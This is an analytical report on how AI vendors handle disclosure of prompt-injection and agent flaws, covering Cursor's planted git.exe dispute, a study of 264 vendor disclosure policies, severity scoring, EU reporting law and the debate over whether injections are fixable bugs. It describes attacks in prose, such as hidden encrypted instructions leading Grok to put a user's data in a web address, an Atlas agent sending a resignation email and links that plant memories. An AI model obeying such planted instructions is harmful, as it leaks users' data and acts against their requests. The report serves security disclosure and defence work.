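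Rehberger withheld the injection text for the unfixed flaws in Windsurf and Cline. That made the attacks harder to copy, but a skilled attacker could probably have reconstructed them, since Rehberger described loading images from unknown servers as one of the most common flaws in AI applications. He also explained in his posts how developers could reduce the risk. For example, Cline's users could require approval before it read files, though this did not protect secrets already in the conversation.

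Rehberger did not update his posts on Devin, Jules, Manus or Cline to record any later fixes. Cognition, Google and Butterfly Effect could have fixed their cloud services without announcing it. There is some evidence that the wider problem persisted in Cline. On 27 August 2025, Mindgard reported that an injection could make Cline leak keys through ping, the same command Amazon had restricted a month earlier. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) made that flaw public in November.

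The same month, Rehberger found that Google's Antigravity could leak data through a tool for reading web pages. The tool had the same name as the one he had exploited in Windsurf, so the weakness had reappeared in a new product despite his earlier post.

### Cursor and the planted program

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. SpaceX bought it in June 2026 for $60 billion, according to The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*. Mindgard reported a flaw in Cursor that did not involve prompt injection or a language model, but Cursor's reason for rejecting the report could also apply to prompt injections.

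When a developer opens a project, Cursor runs Git, the program that tracks changes to code. On Windows, Cursor looked for Git in several places, including the project's folder. An attacker could publish a project containing a malicious program named git.exe. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator. Cursor ran the calculator as soon as the project opened and kept launching more copies until the project was closed. A malicious program would have had the same access to the computer as the developer.

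Mindgard reported the flaw to Cursor's address for security reports on 15 December 2025. It sent a reminder three days later, and in January it asked on LinkedIn for someone to contact. Cursor's security chief replied on 15 January that an automatic invitation to the company's private bug bounty program on HackerOne had failed. He or she then invited Mindgard manually.

The next day, the new report was closed as informative and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report within the day. On 20 January, HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April but heard nothing from Cursor. On 1 June, Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish, and it published on 14 July, 211 days after the first report.

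Cursor was handling other reports during this period. On 13 February, it published an advisory for a flaw involving Git that the firm Novee had reported (The Hacker News, 2026). That flaw bypassed a protection Cursor had built, by letting code escape its sandbox. Mindgard's flaw did not bypass a comparable protection, which may be why Cursor treated it differently.

### Who is responsible for a malicious project

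Cursor replied publicly the day after Mindgard published, in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). It argued that customers decide which projects, prompts and outside content they bring into the editor, and that flaws requiring malicious material to be there already "generally fall outside the scope" of its bug bounty. Cursor added that the attack worked only on Windows and needed a file with a specific name. It recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar projects with restrictions. It also admitted that it should have answered Mindgard sooner.

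Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) replied that a company may choose which reports it pays for, but must still protect its customers. Developers open strangers' code to inspect it and do not expect opening it to run anything. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features that people use Cursor for. Mindgard also doubted that the setting would stop this attack, but had not tested whether it would.

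Mindgard sells AI security testing, but its argument is stronger than Cursor's because a customer can't reasonably take responsibility for a program that starts without a warning. Developers of other tools have treated similar behaviour as their own fault. In 2020, Git Credential Manager Core, which stores programmers' passwords, received a CVE and a fix for running a planted git.exe. In June 2026, Amazon issued a CVE for a flaw that let a malicious project run commands, even though the user first had to mark the project as trusted, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026).

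Cursor's rule, taken literally, would exclude almost every indirect prompt injection, because these attacks all depend on malicious material in something the agent reads. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and the Cursor flaw in Rehberger's series, a data leak through diagrams, received a CVE.

Other AI companies also disagreed about planted programs. According to The Hacker News, the security firm Cymulate reported the same type of flaw in four more products. GitHub paid a bounty for the report on its Copilot command-line tool but later lowered the severity to low. Google accepted the report on Gemini's command-line tool as valid. OpenAI closed the report on its Codex app as not applicable, reasoning that an attacker who could replace git.exe must already have access to the computer. But Cymulate had described a different attack, in which the file arrives with the project. Cursor closed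 the report on its own command-line tool as informative. None of the four companies had released a fix by 4 June, whether or not they had accepted the report.

### A score that counts opening a folder

Cursor published no severity rating, but the security company VulnCheck issued a CVE three days after the disclosure. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) scores the flaw 8.8 under CVSS 3.1. The score marks user interaction as required, but the same record describes the program as running "without any user interaction".

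VulnCheck presumably counted opening the project as interaction in the score but not in the description. As with CoSnitch, marking interaction as "none" would have raised the score to 9.8. Under version 4, VulnCheck classified the interaction as passive, which fits better.

### The repair and the risk to users

In its first statement, Cursor did not promise to change the editor. In August 2026 the company added that the editor now checks Git's location and refuses to run a copy of Git from the open project. It told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

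Publicity probably prompted this fix, but the exact trigger is uncertain. A customer wrote in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, that the press had quoted Cursor as saying it addressed the issue on 13 July. That was the day before Mindgard published, so the warning in June may have been enough to prompt the fix. But in its 15 July statement, Cursor still described the flaw in the present tense and did not mention a fix.

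Publishing the Cursor attack exposed users to more risk than Rehberger's posts on Windsurf and Cline had. The attack was so simple that Mindgard could hardly warn people without explaining how to carry it out. Mindgard recommended that companies block programs from running in project folders, and that other users open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable virtual machine. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a public demonstration of the attack but no real-world use of it.

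The customer's security team paused its use of Cursor when the news came out, then struggled to find official confirmation of a fix. In the same thread, Cursor accepted the criticism and said it would work on how it communicates such issues. VulnCheck's record, last updated on 28 July, lists only version 3.2.16 as affected and gives no fixed version, so a company relying on it could not tell which release was safe.

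## What the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors accept and exclude

Cursor defended its handling of Mindgard's report by citing the scope of its bug bounty, not the severity of the flaw. A vendor's disclosure policy can determine how a report is handled before anyone rates the flaw. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh looked for the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% gave outsiders no way to report a flaw, 40% ran a bug bounty, and only 18% mentioned AI risks.

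### How the researchers compared the policies

The researchers took their sample from product lists kept by Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology. They chose nine categories, including coding assistants and machine-learning platforms, and counted each company once. They then looked for each company's disclosure policy in its website's security contact file, on the main bug bounty platforms and through web searches. They found policies for 168 companies and none for the other 96, though they accept that they may have missed a few.

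Besides the companies with bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 21 companies offered only an email address or a similar contact. Ten companies ran private programmes whose scope only invited researchers could read. Companies that make their own models were the least likely to lack a reporting channel, at 8%, compared with 68% of companies that sell data-science and machine-learning platforms.

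The researchers looked more closely at the 48 policies that mentioned AI. They divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each one by topic, such as an excluded type of flaw or a separate price. Two of them labelled the same 100 passages independently, and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). One researcher labelled the rest alone.

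The study also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to AI rules between 2018 and August 2025. At least one early date looks wrong. The study says the software company Asana was the first to accept prompt injection reports, in June 2020 according to one passage and March 2020 according to another, but the term did not exist until 2022. The later growth is better supported. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, and at least 20 did in 2024.

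The study's cut-off date is a bigger limitation now, because it came before Google's separate AI programme, OpenAI's safety bounty and the 2026 version of Anthropic's rules.

### Fourteen mentions of prompt injection

The table shows how often the policies put the main types of AI flaw in or out of scope. Authorisation flaws let someone do things they aren't allowed to do, and hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact.

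| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These counts are very small. Prompt injection was mentioned 14 times, so at most 14 of the 264 companies, or about 5%, had a written position on it. If two of the ten acceptances had been exclusions, the acceptance rate would have been 57% rather than 71%. The rate for hallucination depends on a single company. The study also gives slightly different percentages for hallucination and harmful output in different places, so the counts are more reliable.

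The study treats prompt injection as one category, although a policy can accept reports of indirect injections and refuse reports of direct ones, as Google's now does. Some of the four companies counted as excluding prompt injection may therefore accept a report of an attack like the one on the landlord's mailbox.

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws defined by the damage they cause. This group, which includes data-access and authorisation flaws, was in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. Piao and colleagues argue that this makes sense, because a vendor should pay to fix a leak of sensitive data whether the cause is SQL injection or prompt injection. An injection that reads a victim's email is also a data-access flaw, so a researcher might do better to begin a report with the stolen email than with the injection. However, the study examined only policies and did not test whether a report's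 wording changes the vendor's decision.

Most companies had not said whether they accept reports of AI flaws. The researchers classed 115 of them as "silent" because their policies or contact pages did not address AI flaws. Cursor was in this group, although it had already fixed prompt injections. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added AI flaws to the lists people choose from when they file a report, so a person can often select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the company accepts it. Seven companies, including the travel site Tripadvisor, refused reports of AI flaws outright. The Brazilian bank Nubank described its refusal as temporary.

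A clear policy did not guarantee a favourable response. The study's most supportive group had nine vendors, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Atlassian. Yet Google took no action on the hidden characters FireTail reported, and Anthropic initially closed Rehberger's report about its file service as out of scope. The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two ways Atlassian's Rovo assistant could leak company data, only one of which had a confirmed fix in August 2026. OpenAI and GitHub were in a less supportive group, which sent reports of AI problems to a separate channel that paid no reward, but GitHub later paid Guan for his attack on Copilot.

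### Reasons for refusing a report

Some companies explained why they excluded certain AI flaws. A company could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Companies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrated harm | 8 | Asana excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact" |
| Expected behaviour | 7 | Skyscanner calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
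| Low risk that the company accepts | 4 | GitHub describes a trade-off between security and usability |
| Cannot be patched | 2 | OpenAI excludes issues that "cannot be fixed directly" |

These reasons cover every kind of AI flaw, including jailbreaks and hallucinations, so the counts don't show how often each reason would apply to prompt injection.

A researcher can answer the first objection with a better demonstration, as Guan did for Anthropic. Five of the nine most supportive companies also waived their exclusions for demonstrable harm. The "expected behaviour" objection is harder to dispute because the vendor decides which behaviour counts as expected.

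Vendors can often fix a flaw in the product even when they can't patch it in the model, as OpenAI did with the email leak in Codex. If a policy excludes "model" problems, triage staff who look only at how an attack began may reject reports of flaws like that one.

None of the five main reasons these policies give for refusing an AI report concerns whether the victim has to click. That matters more after a vendor accepts a report and decides how serious the flaw is and how much to pay.

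### What the programmes pay

The study found 33 bounty programmes that accepted AI flaws and published what they paid. Twenty paid for AI flaws on their ordinary scale. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None of those nine offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaw.

Companies in the higher-paying group often classed their AI products as "core assets", so the higher pay may reflect the product's importance more than the type of attack. Piao and colleagues suggest that the four lower-paying companies may have considered AI flaws less harmful or easier to find.

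Fewer companies published criteria for rating AI flaws than published prices for them. Only four of the nine most supportive companies had such criteria, among them Microsoft, Google and Meta. The next group, 29 companies that had added AI products or flaws to their existing policies, had no separate method for evaluating AI flaws. A researcher who reports an injection to one of these companies usually can't look up whether asking an assistant for a summary counts as user interaction.

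### An attack that works two times in five

Five companies refused reports of AI flaws that researchers could not reproduce reliably. That test is difficult to apply, as an attack on xAI's chatbot, Grok, shows. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a web page that contains encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. A filter that scans the page can't read the instructions, but when a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypts them in the sandbox where it runs code. They then appear as the output of Grok's own program, which Grok treats as more reliable than text from an outside website.

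The instructions tell Grok to put the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and messages from the current conversation into a web address, and to open it. The user does not have to click anything and sees no warning.

Adversa's account gives no success rate, but the company told The Hacker News that the attack had worked in eight of 20 attempts (40%) since June. According to Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* (2026), the other attempts failed because of decryption errors, not because Grok blocked them. Adversa sells protection for AI agents, and these figures come from its own tests.

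OpenAI requires an injection to work at least half the time, so this attack would fall short if xAI had the same rule. But 20 attempts are too few to show that the true success rate is below 50%. If it were exactly 50%, 20 attempts would still produce eight or fewer successes about a quarter of the time.

Triage staff who make only a few attempts could easily miss the flaw altogether. With a success rate of 40%, the chance of three failures in a row is:

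0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

The attack on Grok works about 40% of the time, so about one reviewer in five who tried it three times would never see it work, and might reasonably mark the report as not reproducible. But if 1,000 people asked Grok to summarise the page, about 400 of them would still lose data.

An attack's success rate can also change before anyone reviews the report. Adversa used the same encryption technique to make Google's Gemini produce forbidden content, and that attack worked much less often in August than in June. Adversa could not tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both. A reviewer who tested the attack in August might have doubted an accurate report from June.

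Requiring a minimum success rate keeps staff from chasing one strange answer that never recurs. But the rate measures how reliable the researcher's version of the attack is, and an attacker may be able to improve on it. The cause of the failures also matters, because decryption errors don't dependably protect users, while a filter that stopped 60% of attempts would at least be a defence. The number of attempts, the date and the model version would help a reviewer more than a percentage alone.

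Adversa sent the report to xAI and its HackerOne programme on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged it but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer two further messages in August. There is no sign that xAI rejected the report for being unreliable. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa published its account the next day, 78 days after the report. xAI had been more responsive to Rehberger in 2024, but the result was similar. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes Rehberger's account of how he answered xAI's questions for weeks before the company closed all his reports as informational.

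Adversa never told Google about the Gemini attack because Google's programme excludes jailbreaks. Google had good reasons for that exclusion, but in this case it meant Google got no private report of a technique that could also deliver an indirect injection.

### More reports to check

When more reports arrive, triage staff have less time to test each one repeatedly. HackerOne announced in October 2025 that prompt-injection reports on its platform had risen by 540% in a year. That growth probably started from a small number, and the percentage doesn't show how many reports led to a fix.

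Language models have also made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. According to TechSpot, by 2025 fewer than 5% of the reports to the bug bounty for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, described a real vulnerability. The share had been more than 15% before AI-written reports became common.

Apple responded to the same problem with a quota on reports, which can also block good ones. The security firm Bynario reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, but Apple's quota initially blocked the five it tried to submit.

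Curl and Apple dealt mostly with conventional flaws, which usually behave the same way on every attempt. An injection report may need many more tests, so a quick rejection is more likely to be wrong. That could help explain mistakes such as Bugcrowd's rejection of the OpenAI log-viewer report, though neither Bugcrowd nor OpenAI has blamed the number of reports.

### Legal protection for researchers

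Someone who tests a company's systems without permission may be breaking the law, and in the United States the main risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2022 the Department of Justice said it would no longer bring criminal charges under that law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still sue, so researchers also look for a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules.

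Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of conventional ones. Companies with longer, more developed policies were more likely both to mention AI and to include a safe harbour, so the difference doesn't show that writing about AI made companies more generous.

A promise of legal protection for "security research" may not cover AI researchers who study harmful or unexpected answers instead of break-ins. HackerOne (2026) tried to close this gap on 20 January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement of authorisation and legal protection for people who test AI systems. It builds on a similar 2022 framework for ordinary software. Both are voluntary, so they protect researchers only where a company has adopted them. In its guidance on the 2022 framework, HackerOne excludes research conducted for extortion and advises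 researchers to ask before doing anything borderline.

Protection from a lawsuit gives a researcher no influence over the repair. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers, and reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that even with those contacts, developers dispute the severity of jailbreaks and set their own timetables. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, but researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement and cannot see the grading criteria. Researchers who report an injection through an ordinary bounty are usually freer to publish, as Rehberger's and Mindgard's posts show.

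### When an online service gets a CVE

The Grok flaw has no CVE, but CoSnitch, the one-click attack on Microsoft's Copilot that Varonis published two days earlier, does. Both products run on their makers' servers, and according to the researchers, the Grok attack required less action from the victim. Neither the type of product nor the amount of user action required therefore explains the difference.

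Companies usually assign CVEs to flaws in their own products, and they have considerable discretion over whether to assign them to flaws in cloud services. Microsoft has promised to publish CVEs for its critical cloud flaws, but OpenAI has made no such promise. The lack of a CVE for a flaw in an online assistant is therefore weak evidence that the flaw was minor, and counting CVEs would make Microsoft's assistant look worse than those of companies that publish less.

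Flaws in software that customers install are more likely to get a CVE, because customers need to know which version is safe. Amazon's coding tool Kiro had a flaw that let hidden text on a web page change the tool's settings and run an attacker's code. The Hacker News reports that Amazon patched the flaw and that it has a CVE. But some flaws in installed software have no CVE, including those in Anthropic's GitHub tools.

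An outside organisation can sometimes issue a CVE when the vendor does not, as VulnCheck did for Cursor. Customers of a service such as Grok could learn from a CVE that their conversations might have leaked, and they would have a public record to ask the vendor about, even though the CVE would not help them choose an update.

### The EU's reporting duty

*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reports that voluntary arrangements have mostly governed how companies disclose flaws until now. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has begun to replace some of this discretion with law. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report certain flaws and incidents to the authorities. Most of its other requirements take effect on 11 December 2027.

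The duty applies to severe security incidents and to flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. After learning of such a flaw, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification (European Union, 2024). It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, and it must also inform affected users. These duties cover products that were already on sale.

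The European Commission published its final guidance on the EU Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026 (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Whether the Act covers an AI assistant depends partly on how people use it. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that it covers applications users install, but not software they only access remotely. Claude Desktop, Cursor and Copilot's phone apps are therefore probably covered, while Grok's website, where Adversa carried out its attack, probably isn't.

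The distinction is less clear for the servers behind an app. The law covers remote data processing that is essential to a product's core functions (DLA Piper, 2026). Claude Desktop can't answer a question without Anthropic's servers, so a flaw on those servers could fall under the law. If the same servers also run the website, Anthropic might have to report a flaw that it wouldn't have to report if they ran only the website. Online services outside the law may have duties under other EU rules, notably NIS2, a directive on the security of important services.

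The law requires vendors to report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. For most of the flaws that researchers report, this requirement matters more than the type of product. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, ReLeak, CoSnitch and the Grok attack without finding any malicious use, so on those facts none of them would trigger the duty, even in a covered product. If criminals did exploit a flaw, the vendor would have to report it even if it had rated the flaw low severity.

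Pre-filled links that plant recommendations in an assistant's memory are a harder case, because companies have already used them on real people. In February 2026, Microsoft identified 31 companies doing this, according to The Hacker News. A vendor might argue that its assistant was working as designed, or that a company promoting itself is not a malicious actor. The first argument would be weaker under this law than in a bug bounty, because the law, not the vendor's policy, defines what counts as a vulnerability.

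From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, publish a contact address for reports and have a policy on coordinated disclosure. The 96 companies without a reporting channel will then need to create one if they sell covered products in the EU.

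## Whether easily repeated injections deserve fixes

An EU law will require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities, but security researchers disagree about whether prompt injections count as vulnerabilities. An attacker can usually reword an injection that a vendor has blocked, so some researchers think blocking injections one at a time is close to pointless.

### The case against treating injections as bugs

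*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (Bargury, 2025) objects to disclosure programmes that ask researchers to report each working injection privately. Michael Bargury co-founded Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. He argues that nobody can fix prompt injection and that another working prompt will surface, "often the same day the last one was blocked". A vendor that calls the problem fixed therefore falsely reassures its customers. Private reporting adds to this, because customers never see the demonstration and can't judge how much risk they accepted when they gave an agent access to their email.

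Bargury would treat injections like malware. When a security company finds a new virus, it publishes a hash, a fingerprint of the file, so that everyone can block it. The company doesn't report the virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, and nobody claims that the virus is now fixed. He would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can correct.

The comparison with malware works less well for an attack like EchoLeak, whose victims only asked Copilot a question. When malware infects a computer whose owner did nothing unusual, it has normally exploited a software flaw, and Microsoft does patch those. Bargury's exception for architecture would probably cover the image route that EchoLeak used. If so, he objects mainly to reports that offer only a new wording.

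Thacker, the bug bounty hunter, reached a similar view. He estimates, from his impression of his own work rather than a count, that about 95% of the time an injection is only a delivery mechanism, and the flaw is whatever the product then allows the model to do. His exception is the log-reading assistant, which has no channel to close. For the same reason, he objects to programmes that merge separate injection reports. He advises researchers to name the actual flaw in the title, such as unauthorised email sending, instead of writing "prompt injection".

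In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) replied to Thacker that a flaw without a patch is still a vulnerability. He gives the example of the Pope, who is vulnerable when he walks among crowds even though his job requires it. Admitting this leaves room to consider a body double. Similarly, developers who accept injection as unavoidable may stop looking for a design that prevents it. But Miessler agrees that a bounty report should demonstrate harm, because bounties exist to find specific problems. He and Thacker would apparently handle most reports the same way.

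OpenAI also doubts that a complete solution will come. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Miessler in 2025 that such a solution would require a fundamental advance in computer science. That December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The same post announced a partial repair. OpenAI had trained a model to attack the agent in Atlas, its web browser, and let the model test draft attacks in a simulator before settling on a final version. One of the resulting attacks was an email with planted instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the agent to resist such attacks and gave the new version to every Atlas user. The post is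 evidence that OpenAI thinks this work is worth doing, but it is weaker evidence that the training works, because OpenAI published no figures on how much it helped.

### Does another wording always work?

Willison (2025) rejects the common reply that a defence which works 99% of the time is good enough. A programmer who keeps commands and data apart has complete protection against SQL injection. If the programmer slips up somewhere, correcting the mistake restores it. A filter that misses one injection in a hundred offers nothing comparable, because the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, 250 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of:

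1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ = 0.92

A November 2026 experiment supports Bargury's view but also shows where he overstates it. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working injections and the other found 4,282. They retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 19 tasks and the other failed 11.

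According to the researchers, attack tools find a trick that works and then reword it thousands of times, so a model trained on the results learns to resist a few tricks very thoroughly. A vendor that boasts about how many injections it has blocked may likewise have blocked many versions of a few tricks.

The researchers then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. Afterward, standard injections succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts, but attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still broke up to four of the 40 weak spots. So rewording an injection doesn't always work, even after many tries, but a 10% failure rate would be far too high for an assistant with access to someone's mailbox.

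Most people who plant injections on websites have not been nearly as patient. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, along with two databases of internet servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have missed injections with original wording, and blocking a short list of phrases might stop a smaller share than that figure suggests. Blocking common wordings takes little effort and stops careless attackers, but it is little evidence that a system is safe from a determined one.

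### Closing a route for good

The case for fixing injections is strongest when the vendor can close an exfiltration channel or stop links from submitting prompts automatically, because attackers can't get around either fix by rewording the injection.

Fixing one route may not stop the leaks for good. Microsoft closed the one EchoLeak used, but ReLeak found three others, and Copilot Personal and ChatGPT each needed a second fix to their pre-filled links. In each case, though, the vendor had a specific mistake to correct, as Willison's programmer did. A vendor can list the ways its product sends data out, but not all the sentences an attacker might write.

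Some products, such as an agent that posts code reviews, can't work without the route. The vendor can narrow the agent's permissions but may have to leave the route open.

An attack that is easy to repeat is also easy for criminals to use, and both CVSS and Microsoft take ease of exploitation into account. It is therefore a poor reason to close a report that anyone could produce a new version of the attack within hours, although this is a good reason to avoid a fix that only filters the old version. Google conflated these two points when it replied to FireTail that users would remain just as easy to deceive.

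How easily attackers can find new wordings also affects what researchers should publish. In November 2025 a blog post argued that injection texts are like zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before a fix exists, and that researchers should not share them. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, disagreed. If new wordings are as easy to find as Bargury says, keeping one secret protects very few people. Secrecy makes more sense when the text reveals an open channel that attackers may not know about, which is why Rehberger withheld the text for Windsurf and Cline.

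A severity rating can help customers even if no fix exists. After Guan's attack, an advisory with Anthropic's own critical rating would have given owners who had pinned a version of Security Review a reason to keep strangers' pull requests away from it. Bargury's worry about false comfort is fair, but an advisory can state what remains unfixed. Anthropic instead quietly changed its documentation, which is worse by his standards too.

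### A thousand emails

When a vendor rates an injection that requires user interaction, such as a click, that requirement takes about one point off a CVSS 3.1 score and lowers the rating in Microsoft's AI table by one grade. Both reductions are the same whether almost nobody would click or a third of the staff would.

Field studies of phishing show how much that varies. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to 7,741 addresses at a university. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients. Emails that language models had personalised using web search results about the recipient got clicks from 10.0%. Emails that a researcher had spent seven minutes each on got clicks from 24.2%, but only 99 of these were delivered, so the true rate could easily be 17% or 33%.

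*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation through eight months of simulated phishing. Only 1.8% clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy.

Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 employees a link like SearchLeak's. If every email arrives, everyone is signed in to Copilot, and the attack works whenever someone clicks, the number of victims is 1,000 multiplied by the click rate.

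| Email | Click rate | Victims per 1,000 | Reduction in CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% | 18 | About 1 point |
| Generic, university study | 3.9% | 39 | About 1 point |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | 100 | About 1 point |
| Personalised by hand | 24.2% | 242 | About 1 point |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% | 308 | About 1 point |
| Attack that needs no click | Not applicable | Up to 1,000 | None |

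The most effective lure produces 17 times as many victims as the least effective, yet both get the same severity score. If the attack worked only 40% of the time, like the one on Grok, the number of victims would fall by the same proportion for every lure, so the ratio would not change.

FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, from the organisation that maintains the system, explains that the base score describes a flaw's fixed characteristics and assumes a reasonable worst case. CVSS does not forecast the number of victims. A click rate depends on the email, which the attacker can rewrite. But if the score assumes the worst case, the relevant email is the one about the vacation policy, which almost a third of recipients clicked on.

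Many attackers also need only one victim. If each of *n* recipients clicks independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one click is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With just 20 recipients, the chance that at least one clicks is 55% for generic emails, 88% for those personalised by AI and more than 99% for those personalised by hand. Needing a click therefore barely hinders a thief who wants any mailbox in a particular company, but it removes between 69% and 98% of the victims for someone trying to reach as many people as possible. A fixed reduction in the severity rating for attacks that need a click can't be right for both cases.

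The figure in the last row of the table is a maximum, because an attack like EchoLeak also depends on what employees ask Copilot. If fewer than 100 of the 1,000 employees asked a suitable question, the zero-click attack would affect fewer people than the AI-written link but would still get the higher rating.

Czybik and colleagues put the cost of sending personalised emails at about $0.03 each, so the 100 victims in the example would cost the attacker $30. Their participants may have been more careful than usual, because they had received phishing advice a week before the test emails began.

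The studies count clicks. In ordinary phishing, the victim often still has to type in a password after clicking, whereas SearchLeak needed only the click. The click rates are therefore a better guide to how often one-click attacks on assistants would succeed than to how often most of the phishing that the studies imitated would.

### What a click gives the defender

A required click does give a company extra chances to stop the attack. A filter may remove the email, the browser may show a warning, or the employee may decide against clicking. The example above leaves out filtering, because the email systems in both field studies were set to let the test messages through. In the healthcare study, staff got this setting wrong for two groups, and Microsoft's Office 365 quarantined nearly all of the test emails.

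Language models can also detect phishing emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails, and it classified them with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. If a filter removed 97% of the emails in the example, three people would fall for the AI-personalised link instead of 100. Filtering is a much better argument for the discount than users' good sense.

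Email filters are less likely to stop pre-filled links, because these lead to genuine websites that filters tend to trust. An attacker can also put the link on a web page, where an email filter never sees it. Zero-click attacks also have to get past filters, and EchoLeak did. Companies can search their email for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", and Microsoft has published ready-made searches, but attackers can choose other words.

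Employees' judgement adds limited protection. In the healthcare study, training after a failed test lowered the click rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average, and 56% of employees clicked at least once over the eight months. Ho and colleagues concluded that people who avoid one phishing email will not necessarily avoid the next.

Giving an attack a lower severity rating because it needs user interaction is easiest to defend when a filter can recognise the attack's link or the user can read the prompt before sending it. CVSS 3.1 and Microsoft's AI table also lower the rating for all other attacks that need user interaction.

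### What attackers have done so far

The best evidence of pre-filled links in real use comes from Microsoft. Over 60 days, its researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts that tried to change an assistant's memory. All of them came from real businesses promoting themselves, including one security vendor. The prompts typically told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

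The businesses needed no skill. Microsoft traced the prompts to free link generators, whose makers advertise them as a way to get more recommendations from AI. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, where a biased answer could do serious damage. But Microsoft's examples of damage are hypothetical, including one in which a small firm loses its reserves on cryptocurrency. Microsoft counted prompts, not the people who clicked or the memories that changed, and it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour that others had reported.

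Few prompt injections on the open web are meant to steal information. Of the 15,387 that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 13 were written to extract information, nine of them targeting only the system prompt and four targeting secrets. More than half of the total disrupted the model's work, for example by telling it to produce nonsense, often to interfere with software that collects text from websites. Thousands more were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, or to expose bots.

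Few of these injections would have worked on a leading product. The researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. The commercial models followed the injected instructions in five of 800 trials (0.6%), while small open models given plain text did so in 8%. The trials tested only simple summaries, so they don't show what an agent with access to email would have done.

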